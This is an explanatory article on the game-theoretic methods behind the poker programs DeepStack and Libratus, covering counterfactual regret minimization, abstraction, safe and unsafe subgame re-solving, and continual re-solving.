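# Continual re-solving and public belief states in the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus

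## What is heads-up no-limit poker, and what counts as playing it well?

DeepStack and Libratus are programs that play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL), a two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any number of chips up to all they have left. They were the first programs to beat professionals at it. DeepStack won in November and December 2016 (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *DeepStack*), and Libratus won in January 2017 (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*). Like chess programs, both programs work out much of their strategy during play, for the position they have reached. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, recalls that researchers long thought this impossible in games with hidden cards.

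### One game of HUNL

A match consists of many games, each a single deal played from start to finish. Before any cards are dealt, the player in the dealer's position puts a small blind of 50 chips into the pot, and the other player puts in a big blind of 100. Each player then receives two private cards, called a hand. Four rounds of betting follow. The first, the pre-flop, comes before any public cards are dealt. Three public cards are dealt face up before the second round (the flop), a fourth before the third (the turn) and a fifth before the last (the river).

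On their turn, a player can fold, call or raise. Folding gives the pot to the opponent and ends the game. Calling matches the opponent's last wager and normally closes the round. If there is no wager to match, calling adds no chips and is known as checking. Raising matches the wager and adds more, in any whole number of chips from a set minimum up to the player's remaining stack. If neither player has folded after the river, both show their hands, and the pot goes to whoever has the stronger five-card combination from their own two cards and the five public ones.

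Both players start every game with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, regardless of how the previous game ended, and they take turns as dealer. Because the chips reset, results from thousands of games can be averaged together.

Researchers usually measure the size of such a game by counting its decision points, or information sets. An information set is everything one player knows at a decision: their own hand, the public cards and the betting so far. A player who holds two kings before the flop could be facing any of 1,225 opposing hands and, unable to tell which, has to act the same way against all of them. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the information sets of HUNL exactly and found 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ after merging situations that differ only by a swap of suits. Most of them come from the freedom to vary bets in small increments.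 An earlier competition version with the same 200-big-blind stacks, but a big blind of 2 chips instead of 100, has only 1.4 × 10⁴⁸. Limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

### Ranges, bluffs and equilibrium

The public cards and the betting so far make up the public state, the part of the game that both players can see. A strategy specifies how often to take each available action at every information set, and a mixed strategy leaves some of those choices to chance. Anyone who knows a player's strategy can work out that player's range, the probability distribution over the hands the player may hold at a given public state. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold either of two hands, always raises with the stronger one and raises one time in three with the weaker. After a raise, the range is three quarters the stronger hand and one quarter the weaker.

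*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) retells a toy game by Ankenman and Chen that shows why good players have to bluff with some of their losing hands but not all. The pot holds one chip. Player One is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand and knows which, but Player Two does not. Player One can bet or check, and a check leads straight to a showdown. If Player One bets, Player Two can call or fold. Suppose Player One has one chip to bet. If Player One never bluffs, Player Two can fold to every bet, and Player One wins half a chip per game on average. If Player One always bluffs, Player Two can call every bet, and the average is still half a chip. Player One's best plan is to bet every winning hand and half of the losing ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, calling and folding are worth the same to Player Two,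 and Player One averages three quarters of a chip whatever Player Two does.

If Two calls half the time, One has no better plan either, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In the toy game, never bluffing and always bluffing both have an exploitability of a quarter of a chip.

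HUNL has two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. In games of this kind, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average against anybody, and needs no model of the opponent. Schmid points out that this guarantee makes equilibrium an attractive target. The guarantee disappears with three or more players, and even with two, equilibrium play can miss chances to win more. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each action a third of the time and wins nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock. A player who noticed the habit could win every game by playing paper, but would become exploitable in turn. In poker, many mistakes do lose chips against an equilibrium strategy, but it still isn't the way to win the most from a weak opponent. DeepStack and Libratus aim for a strategy that nobody can beat by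 much.

Researchers measure both winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. A strategy with an exploitability above 750 therefore does worse against its worst-case opponent than folding every hand would. According to Moravčík and colleagues, professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/g a sizable margin.

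### Regret matching and CFR

Both programs build on an algorithm for approximating equilibria, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced. At its core is a simple rule, regret matching: choose each action in proportion to how much better off it would have left you in the past. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, work the rule through for rock-paper-scissors with a one-dollar stake. You play rock, the opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so your regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, which makes a regret of 2. In the next game you therefore play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Say chance picks scissors, and the opponent plays rock:

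| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from game 1 (rock against paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities for game 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from game 2 (scissors against rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for game 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An opponent who knew the rule could predict the bias in your next move and exploit it. The rule becomes useful when a computer plays both sides and updates both by regret matching. The strategies vary widely from round to round, but their average over all rounds converges to an equilibrium, and the computer keeps that average.

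Poker has many decisions in sequence, and CFR applies regret matching separately at each information set. The regret for an action is the value of always taking it there minus the value of the current strategy. The algorithm weights this difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that information set if the player had done everything to reach it. Hence "counterfactual": a player's own reluctance to enter a situation does not count. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual information sets, so driving down each one drives down the whole. After T rounds of self-play the average regret is at most

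Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs, N the number of the player's information sets and A the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regret is below some small ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. Since the bound shrinks as 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set, which takes far too much memory for HUNL. Limit hold'em needs 523 terabytes, which a determined research group could manage, and in 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved that game with a faster variant of CFR. HUNL needs about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes by Johanson's count, and a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

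### Solving a smaller game in advance

Until DeepStack and Libratus, the leading programs handled the game's size by solving a smaller version, called an abstraction, and playing its solution in the real game. Card abstraction groups similar hands and treats them identically, so a king-high flush and a queen-high flush might share a strategy. Action abstraction allows only a handful of bet sizes. Together they reduced HUNL from 10¹⁶⁰ situations to roughly 10¹⁴, few enough for CFR. Brown and Sandholm use the term "blueprint" for the resulting strategy for the whole game, which the computer works out before a match begins.

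Low exploitability inside the abstraction does not guarantee low exploitability in the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues, who solved an abstraction of limit hold'em almost perfectly, warned that an opponent might exploit such a strategy by playing in ways the abstraction leaves out. Schmid notes that a strictly finer abstraction can yield a more exploitable strategy, although in practice larger abstractions tend to play better. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found several no-limit programs more exploitable than a player who always folds.

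In no-limit play the opponent can also bet an amount that the abstraction does not contain, an off-tree action. The program then has to treat the bet as one of the sizes it knows. The crude way is to round a bet of $101 to $100. Claudico, a program that Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University before Libratus, rounded at random. If x is the actual bet as a fraction of the pot, and A and B are the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction, Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

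(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and as B otherwise. For a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, x is 0.2. With a check (A = 0) and a quarter-pot bet (B = 0.25) as the nearest sizes, the formula gives 1/6. One time in six, then, Claudico responded to a real bet of 100 chips as though the opponent had checked.

In the spring of 2015, Claudico played 80,000 games against four leading specialists at a casino in Pittsburgh and lost by 91 mbb/g. Its blueprint had taken several months to compute on 961 processor cores. The match used duplicate scoring, in which two of the humans played the same deals from opposite sides to cancel some of the luck, yet Ganzfried reports that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the usual 95%. Doug Polk, one of the four, had earlier beaten another professional by a larger margin, about 247 mbb/g, though over only 15,000 games, where luck has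 a larger effect.

Individual games show the effect of rounding more clearly than the total does. In one, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop with about half of its chips already in the pot. It needed to win roughly 25% of the time to justify a call, and it would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's pair of nines. The rounding had replaced the opponent's raise with a smaller one, so Claudico looked up a strategy for a pot to which it had contributed about 7,000 chips, instead of the actual figure of close to 10,000. In another game, a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The formula had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing three quarters of its stack.

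Polk reviewed the logs of both games with Ganzfried and agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the program assumed. Ganzfried concluded that a better rounding formula would not fix the problem. An abstraction small enough to solve can include only a few bet sizes, so the gaps between them are wide, and an error about the size of the pot carries over into every later decision. Human opponents who know about the flaw can also choose bets that fall in the gaps, and Polk seems to have considered it Claudico's biggest weakness.

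On the river, Claudico instead solved the rest of the game during play, starting from the actual size of the pot. Polk thought its river play was the strongest part of the program. Ganzfried suggested the obvious next step of extending this approach to earlier rounds. But the river solver assumed that both players had followed the blueprint up to that point, and Ganzfried acknowledged that a solution based on this assumption might not be part of any equilibrium of the full game.

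## Why can part of a poker game not be solved alone, and how does re-solving fix this?

The best move in chess depends only on the current position and what may follow from it, so a chess program can analyse that part of the game and ignore the rest, including how the position arose. Researchers used the same independence to solve checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ states, one part at a time. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) point out in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* that this also saves memory, because cutting a game of S states halfway to the end leaves parts of only about √S states each, and the computer has to hold just one at a time.

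In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow a public state, starting from all the hands the players may hold there. It has to include all of those hands because a player who cannot tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both.

### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to show why a subgame cannot be solved from its rules and payoffs alone. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player One sees it. Player One can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns Player One 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If Player One plays, Player Two has to guess how the coin landed. Player One loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The subgame begins when Player One chooses to play.

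Suppose Player Two guesses heads with probability q. Playing is then worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q to Player One if the coin landed heads, and 2q − 1 if it landed tails. In each case, Player One plays or sells, whichever is worth more.

| Player Two guesses heads | Player One's best choice with heads | Player One's best choice with tails | Player One's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Sell, +0.50 | Play, +1.00 | +0.75 |
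| Never | Play, +1.00 | Sell, −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 25% of the time | Either, +0.50 | Either, −0.50 | 0 |

For any q, Player One's average is the distance between q and 1/4. Player Two therefore breaks even only by guessing heads exactly 25% of the time, and cannot do better because Player One can average zero by selling every coin.

If the sale prices are swapped, so that Player One loses 50 cents by selling a head and gains 50 cents by selling a tail, Player Two has to make playing a head worth −0.50 to Player One. Since 1 − 2q equals −0.50 when q is 3/4, Player Two should now guess heads 75% of the time instead of 25%. The coin, the guesses and the payoffs inside the subgame are the same as before. The right strategy changed because the value of selling changed, even though Player One chose not to sell. Similarly, a poker opponent who raised could have called or folded instead, and the value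 of those options with each hand affects how one should respond to the raise.

### Unsafe solving

The simplest way to solve a subgame alone is to assume, as Claudico did on the river, that both players followed the blueprint until they reached it. This assumption determines both players' ranges, and the computer solves the subgame as if chance had dealt their hands from those ranges. Researchers call this unsafe solving because the new strategy can be more exploitable than the one it replaces.

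Brown and Sandholm demonstrate the problem with a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss. Player One plays three quarters of the time with heads and half of the time with tails. Player Two guesses heads half of the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays Player One a dollar. Player One's best response to Player Two's strategy is to sell heads and play tails, which earns 50 cents on average.

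Unsafe solving assumes that Player One follows the blueprint. Under the blueprint, 3/8 of all tosses are played heads and 1/4 are played tails, so a played coin shows heads 60% of the time. Player Two's best response is to guess heads every time. But Player One can then sell every head and play every tail, which raises Player One's average payoff from 50 cents to 75. Player Two has solved the subgame correctly for the assumed range but ends up with a worse strategy.

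Solving part of a game alone can fail even when the solver starts from the right range. Burch and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice hidden. In equilibrium, the first player chooses each action a third of the time. Every reply is then worth zero to the second player, so a solver that takes this range as fixed can return any strategy, including "always rock". The first player can then switch to paper and win every game.

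*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which the solution also jumps. Two players each choose heads or tails, and Player One earns 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails and nothing otherwise. If Player One believes that the opponent picks heads more than two thirds of the time, the best response is to always pick heads, and if the belief is slightly below two thirds, it is to always pick tails. At exactly two thirds, the opponent's equilibrium frequency, every strategy is equally good. Player One's equilibrium strategy is also to pick heads two thirds of the time, but no fixed belief about the opponent makes it the only best response.

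### The re-solving gadget

A safe method guarantees that using the new solution inside the subgame and the old strategy everywhere else is no more exploitable than using the old strategy throughout. Burch and colleagues found the first such method. It doesn't assume how the opponent reached the subgame, and it limits what the opponent can gain there with each hand.

The limits are counterfactual values. For each hand the opponent may hold, the program stores what the hand would be worth to an opponent who had played to reach the subgame with it and then responded as well as possible to the old strategy. The program then builds a gadget game, which is the subgame with one extra choice at the start:

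1. Chance deals both players' hands. The probabilities reflect the cards and the re-solving player's own earlier play, but leave out the opponent's earlier play.
2. The opponent looks at their hand and either takes its stored value, which ends the game, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues under the normal rules.

The program solves the gadget game with CFR or another algorithm, plays its own part of the solution and discards the opponent's part. The only information it needs from earlier play is its own range and one number for each opposing hand.

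In Coin Toss, suppose that Player Two once knew the correct strategy of guessing heads 25% of the time but kept only the values of the two sides, 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails. In the gadget game, Player One takes the better of 0.50 and 1 − 2q with heads, and the better of −0.50 and 2q − 1 with tails. The average is

½ × max(0.50, 1 − 2q) + ½ × max(−0.50, 2q − 1),

which is again the distance between q and 1/4. Player Two minimises it by guessing heads 25% of the time, so the two numbers are enough to recover the lost strategy. The option to sell does not appear in the gadget game, but the stored values carry its effect. With the sale prices swapped, the stored values would be −0.50 and 0.50, and the same calculation would give 75%.

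The argument that re-solving cannot raise exploitability has two steps. The first shows that no opposing hand gains from the new strategy. In the gadget game, the opponent can take the stored value with every hand, so any solution gives them at least the total of the stored values. It also gives them no more than that total, because the re-solving player can always keep the old strategy, against which entering the subgame is worth no more than the stored value for any hand. If entering against the new strategy were worth more than the stored value for one hand, the opponent could enter with that hand, take the stored value with all the others, and get more than the total. The new strategy would then not be a solution, so no such hand exists.

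The second step is to reason backwards from the subgame to the start of the game. At the opponent's last decision before the subgame, the actions that lead elsewhere are worth what they were before, and the action that leads into the subgame is worth no more than it was, so the value of the best action cannot have risen. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision. So even an opponent who knows the new strategy and replans the whole game around it gains nothing.

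In practice both the old strategy and the new solution contain small errors. Let ε₁ be the most that an opponent could add to any stored value by playing perfectly against the old strategy, and let ε₂ be the exploitability of the solution within the gadget game. Burch and colleagues proved that exploitability in the full game rises by at most

(N − 1) × ε₁ + ε₂,

where N is the number of information sets the opponent may be in at the start of the subgame. On the river in HUNL, the opponent may hold any of 1,081 hands, so in the worst case the errors in the stored values count more than a thousand times over.

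Burch and colleagues checked the method on Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, kept its first-round strategy, and for the second round kept only the value of each hand in each of the five subgames. When they re-solved the subgames from these values, exploitability fell towards zero at the expected rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations. An unsafe solver's exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per game. The extra choice in the gadget game made the safe solver only about 0.1% slower.

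Burch and colleagues also tried to repair a flawed blueprint, which came from an abstraction of Leduc hold'em and had an exploitability of 0.382 chips per game. Safe re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 iterations, while the unsafe solver ended at 0.39. Against the original blueprint, however, the unsafe solver won slightly more, by about 0.004 chips per game, because it assumes that the opponent plays the blueprint, which was true in this case. Burch and colleagues accept that unsafe solving may be the better choice for anyone with reliable information about how the opponent plays.

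### Solving a game without storing the solution

If a few values can replace a subgame's strategy, a computer can solve a game without holding the whole solution in memory. Burch and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called CFR-D, which divides the game into a trunk of early decisions and a set of subgames below it. In each round of self-play, the computer solves the subgames one at a time for the ranges that the current trunk strategy produces. After solving each one, it uses the resulting value of each hand to update regrets in the trunk, adds these values to a running average and deletes the subgame's solution. At the end it has a strategy for the trunk and a list of average hand values at the top of each subgame. Re-solving rebuilds the missing subgame strategies during play.

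Each of these solves treats the players' ranges as fixed, as unsafe solving does. This is harmless here because CFR-D never plays the resulting strategies and only uses the values to update the trunk strategy on each iteration. DeepStack later replaced the solves with a neural network that predicts the values.

After T rounds, a player's average regret is at most

Δ × N₁ × √A / √T + N₂ × ε,

where Δ and A mean the same as in the CFR bound, N₁ is the number of information sets in the trunk, N₂ the number at the top of the subgames and ε the error in each subgame solution. The first term is the ordinary CFR bound, restricted to the trunk. The second does not shrink with more rounds, so careless subgame solutions put a floor under the final error. Better subgame solutions help only up to a point, however. In the Leduc experiments, exploitability fell as the computer spent more iterations on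 each subgame, then levelled off at the error that remained from the trunk and from re-solving.

The subgame solutions must also be optimal for hands that a player would never bring into the subgame, because the gadget game needs a value for each of those hands in case the opponent holds one. CFR handles such hands automatically, but some other solvers ignore them and need a correction afterwards.

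CFR-D uses less memory than ordinary CFR but more computing time. Ordinary CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach an error of ε. CFR-D needs that many iterations in the trunk and, during each one, about as many for each subgame, so the total is on the order of 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as much work, compared with four times for ordinary CFR. Burch and colleagues calculated that CFR-D could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes of memory, although the complete strategy alone takes up more than 200 terabytes, but that the computation would take too long to be practical.

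### The max-margin gadget

Burch and colleagues designed their gadget mainly to reconstruct a good strategy from a compact record, and it is less suited to improving a bad one. Against the poor Coin Toss blueprint, playing a head is worth 0 to Player One and playing a tail is worth 0.50, and these stored values act as limits. Any strategy that guesses heads at least half of the time and tails at least a quarter of the time stays within both. The blueprint does so, and a solver could therefore return it unchanged, including the forfeits, which are worse than any guess. The master's thesis *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016) also argues that the method preserves quality but offers no incentive to look for the largest gain.

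*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid, Ha and colleagues, 2016) proposes an alternative called max-margin solving. The margin of an opposing hand is its stored value minus what it can earn against the new strategy. The re-solving gadget only requires that no margin be negative, while max-margin solving looks for the strategy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If an opponent's best line of play leads into the subgame, exploitability then falls by an amount at least proportional to the smallest margin.

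The max-margin gadget removes the option of taking the stored value. It subtracts each hand's stored value from all of that hand's later payoffs, and the opponent begins by choosing which hand to hold. Chance then deals the re-solving player's hand as before. An opponent who plays well picks the hand whose value has dropped least compared with the old strategy. This drop is the hand's margin, so the re-solving player has to raise the smallest margin first.

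In Coin Toss, if Player Two guesses heads with probability q and never forfeits, the margin for heads is 2q − 1 and the margin for tails is 1.5 − 2q. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at q = 5/8, where both are $0.25. The table compares this with the other strategies for the same subgame.

| Player Two's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Player One's average at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
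| Poor blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Max-margin solution | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Best strategy within the re-solving limits | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |

Max-margin solving improves on the blueprint, but a 50–50 guess, which is also a valid solution of the plain re-solving gadget, is better still. The max-margin solution gives up some of the possible gain on tails to lower the value of playing heads, even though Player One would do better to sell heads anyway. Neither the max-margin gadget nor the plain one can reach the equilibrium from this blueprint, because guessing heads only 25% of the time would let a played head earn more than its stored value of 0. Libratus's version of the gadget takes into account earlier alternatives such as selling.

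### What happens in small poker games

Safe methods existed for about three years before Libratus, but poker programs did not use them. Brown and Sandholm explain in the Libratus paper that these methods did substantially worse than unsafe solving when programs played each other. But results between programs are weak evidence of how a strategy would do against a worst-case opponent, and HUNL is too large to calculate exploitability exactly. So Brown and Sandholm built smaller versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds. They limited both players to two bet sizes so that off-tree actions would not affect the result. The program followed a blueprint until the last betting round, then either kept following it or solved the subgame once.

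| Exploitability in mbb/g | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving gave the best result in the small game and nearly the best in the three-round game, but in the large two-round game it made the blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. Safe solving reduced exploitability by a factor of more than four in all three games. The figures for the small game are less certain than the others because the two researchers' 2017 paper gives the same digits with the decimal point one place to the left. The ratios between the methods are the same in both versions.

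The "safe" row is also not strictly safe. It shows a version of Libratus's method, which replaces the opponent's best-response values with estimates of what each hand would be worth if both sides played well. These estimates can be too high or too low, so exploitability could in principle rise, though only by a limited amount. The 2017 paper also reports the strictly safe methods, which did much worse. In the three-round game, the re-solving gadget reduced exploitability from 346 to 252 and max-margin solving reduced it to 234, whereas unsafe solving reached 79. In the large two-round game, the re-solving gadget and max-margin solving reached 23.1 and 19.5 respectively, about half of the blueprint's 41.4. The strict guarantee holds in every case, but relying on it gives up much of the possible improvement.

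The 2017 paper also varied the quality of the blueprint by changing how many groups its card abstraction sorted hands into. In the large two-round game, unsafe solving worked well with the coarser blueprints, lowering exploitability from 284 to 66 with 200 groups and from 165 to 38 with 2,000. It failed with the best blueprint, which had 30,000 groups, so a test on only the coarser ones would have missed the problem.

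### Solutions of unequal quality

The Coin Toss table shows that one gadget game can have several equilibria. They all have the same value in the gadget game, but Player Two's losses in the full game differ. Against the best opponent, the 50–50 guess loses 25 cents on average and the old blueprint loses 50. CFR may return either kind. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that gadget games typically have infinitely many equilibria and that the choice among them matters a great deal.

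This happens because the opponent can take the stored value instead of playing on. If the opponent does so with a certain hand, that hand never enters the subgame, and the solver gains nothing by responding to it better than the limit requires. In the full game, even an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy may well reach the subgame with that hand.

The remedy is to assume that the opponent sometimes enters by mistake. Kubíček and colleagues require the opponent to make each opening choice with at least a tiny probability, and they define a gadget game sequential equilibrium as one that remains as that probability shrinks to zero. The re-solving player must then play sensibly against every hand. Game theorists have long used refinements of this kind, but most require small mistakes at every decision, which often makes the calculation numerically unstable. This one requires them only at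 the opponent's opening choice. Kubíček and colleagues proved that for every equilibrium of the gadget game there is a refined one that does at least as well against every opposing hand.

The refinement needs a prior, which specifies how likely the mistakes are with each hand. Kubíček and colleagues take it from the opponent's range under the blueprint, the same range that unsafe solving relies on. In a refined solution, though, the range is used only to choose among strategies that already respect the limits, so a wrong range cannot make the result worse than the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the blueprint's range makes a played coin 60% likely to be a head, which favours guessing heads. Unsafe solving therefore has Player Two guess heads 100% of the time, while the refined re-solving gadget stops at 75%, the most that the limit on tails allows. The gadget gets rid of the forfeits, but Player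 One can still average 50 cents, the same as against the blueprint, so the misleading prior leaves Player Two neither worse nor better off.

For larger games, Kubíček and colleagues used Leduc hold'em and small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game with numbered cards, and Liar's Dice. For each game they took 25 blueprints from successive stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more at random. They re-solved every subgame at a set depth with both gadgets, using no prior, an equal prior for all hands or the blueprint's prior, and measured exploitability exactly. The refined solutions were never noticeably worse than the ordinary ones and often much better, in some cases with less than half the exploitability. Where unsafe solving did well, the re-solving gadget with the blueprint's prior did about as well. Unsafe solving again got worse as the blueprint improved, but the refined solutions did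 not.

The experiments also cast doubt on the common view that max-margin solving is the better of the two safe methods. It often beat plain re-solving without a prior, but with the blueprint's prior, the re-solving gadget did better in Leduc hold'em. DeepStack's developers had already found in early tests that plain re-solving worked better for them, and researchers attributed this to errors in the values. But Kubíček and colleagues constructed a game with exact values in which max-margin solving still rules out every equilibrium of the full game, while the re-solving gadget allows one. Max-margin solving targets the hand with the smallest improvement over the blueprint, so a peculiar blueprint can make it target the wrong hand.

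The methods also played each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, re-solving at every decision and looking only a short way ahead. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel but poorly in Liar's Dice, and max-margin solving did the reverse. Only the re-solving gadget with the blueprint's prior did well in both. Kubíček and colleagues did not test the refinement on Texas hold'em, so it is unknown whether it would have helped DeepStack or Libratus.

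If the blueprint is bad enough, no choice of solution can make up for it. Kubíček and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that always plays rock. An opponent who plays scissors against it always loses, so the stored value for scissors is −1, the lowest possible. The re-solving player can keep it there only by always playing rock. That is therefore the only solution to both gadgets, and it loses every game to paper. It is still safe in the technical sense, because it is no worse than the blueprint. How well a re-solving program plays depends on the values it starts from, and DeepStack and Libratus obtain theirs in different ways.

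## How does continual re-solving play a whole game?

Re-solving needs an existing strategy to start from, but DeepStack has no blueprint. Whenever it has to act, it solves the subgame starting at the current public state, takes one action and discards the strategy. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. It works because each solve also produces the values that the next solve needs as limits.

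*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík et al., 2021) describes continual re-solving as the counterpart of classical game search for games with hidden information. Unlike a chess program, a poker program has to keep some record of how the players reached the current state. In continual re-solving, this record is two vectors, or lists of numbers.

### The two vectors

The first vector is the program's own range. Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible hands, and the vector holds the probability of each one, given how the program has played so far. It includes the 1,325 hands the program does not hold because the opponent cannot see the program's cards, and the range is what an opponent who knew the program's strategy would believe. To avoid giving its hand away, the program has to work out how it would play every hand it might hold, and then play the one it has.

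The second vector holds a counterfactual value for each opposing hand. These values are the limits in the next gadget game, where the opponent can take the stored value for their hand instead of playing on.

At the start of a game, the program's range is uniform, and the limit for each opposing hand is what that hand is worth before any betting. DeepStack computes these starting values by solving from the beginning of the game, with the same shortcuts that it uses during play. After that, three rules keep the vectors up to date:

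- **After its own action,** the program multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability of taking that action with it, and rescales the results to add up to 1 (Bayes' rule). It replaces the opponent's limits with the values that it has just computed for the chosen action.
- **After a public card,** it sets the probability of every hand that contains the card to zero and rescales the rest. It replaces the limits with the values that its last solve produced for that card.
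- **After an opponent's action,** it changes neither vector.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the program may hold one of three hands, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It solves the subgame, and the solution is to bet 90% of the time with the first hand, 10% with the second and 60% with the third. It then bets. Multiplying each hand's probability by its betting frequency gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.12, which add up to 0.60, the overall probability of a bet. Dividing by 0.60 gives a new range of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20. The opponent calls, and the next public card is one of the two cards in the second hand. The program can no longer be holding that hand, so its range becomes 0.79, 0 and 0.21.

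The table adds an opponent with a strong, medium or weak hand. The opponent's values, in chips, are invented and don't account for the rule that two players cannot hold the same card. Folding is worth −50 because the opponent has already put 50 into the pot.

| | Program's range | Opponent's limits (strong, medium, weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program acts | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | +104, −10, −38 |
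| The program bets | 0.75, 0.05, 0.20 | +120, −30, −50 |
| The opponent calls | 0.75, 0.05, 0.20 | +120, −30, −50 |
| A public card rules out the program's second hand | 0.79, 0, 0.21 | +40, +130, −100 |

The bet replaces all three limits. If the program had checked, it would have stored a different set of values from the same solve, say +80, +20 and −20. The program bets 60% of the time overall, so before it acts the strong hand is worth 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 = 104, which equals the old limit. The limit applies to this average, so a hand may gain after one of the program's actions if it loses enough after another.

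The call changes nothing, but when the public card is dealt, the program again replaces all three limits, using the values for that card after a call. In this example, the card helps the medium hand. The program can look up the values for a card only if its last solve reached the next public card, and Schmid explains that DeepStack's solves always do.

### Inside one solve

Moravčík and colleagues published the procedure as pseudocode. It takes the public state, the two vectors and the program's actual hand. It starts with an arbitrary strategy for both players and an arbitrary range for the opponent, and then repeats three steps 1,000 times, or 2,000 times on the river:

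1. **Compute the value of every hand.** The program passes both ranges down the tree of possible actions, multiplying the acting player's range by the probability of each action along the way. Where the game ends, the payoffs and the two ranges determine what each hand is worth to each player. The program passes these values back up the tree. At each decision, the value of the acting player's hand is an average over the actions, weighted by that player's strategy. For the other player it is a plain sum, because the acting player's probabilities are already part of the range that produced the values.
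2. **Update the strategies.** The program adds to the regret for each action and applies regret matching at every decision, as in ordinary CFR.
3. **Update the opponent's range.** For each opposing hand, the program compares the value of entering the subgame with the stored limit, and regret matching turns the accumulated regrets into a probability of entering. These probabilities become the opponent's range in the next round.

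After the last round, the program averages its strategies, leaving out at least the first half of the rounds because early strategies are poor. It then draws an action at random using the average strategy's probabilities for its actual hand and updates both vectors. The new limits are each opposing hand's average value after the chosen action.

These averages are self-play values. They show what each hand earned against the program's strategies while the opponent was still learning, which is slightly less than a best response would earn. The proof that DeepStack is sound assumes best-response values, but Moravčík and colleagues used self-play values because, in early tests on smaller games, they produced strategies that were generally less exploitable and did better against other programs. They suggest that best-response limits would rise during a game, because every solve is a little inexact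 and gives a perfect opponent slightly more than it should, and that self-play values offset this rise because they are a little too low. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for this choice.

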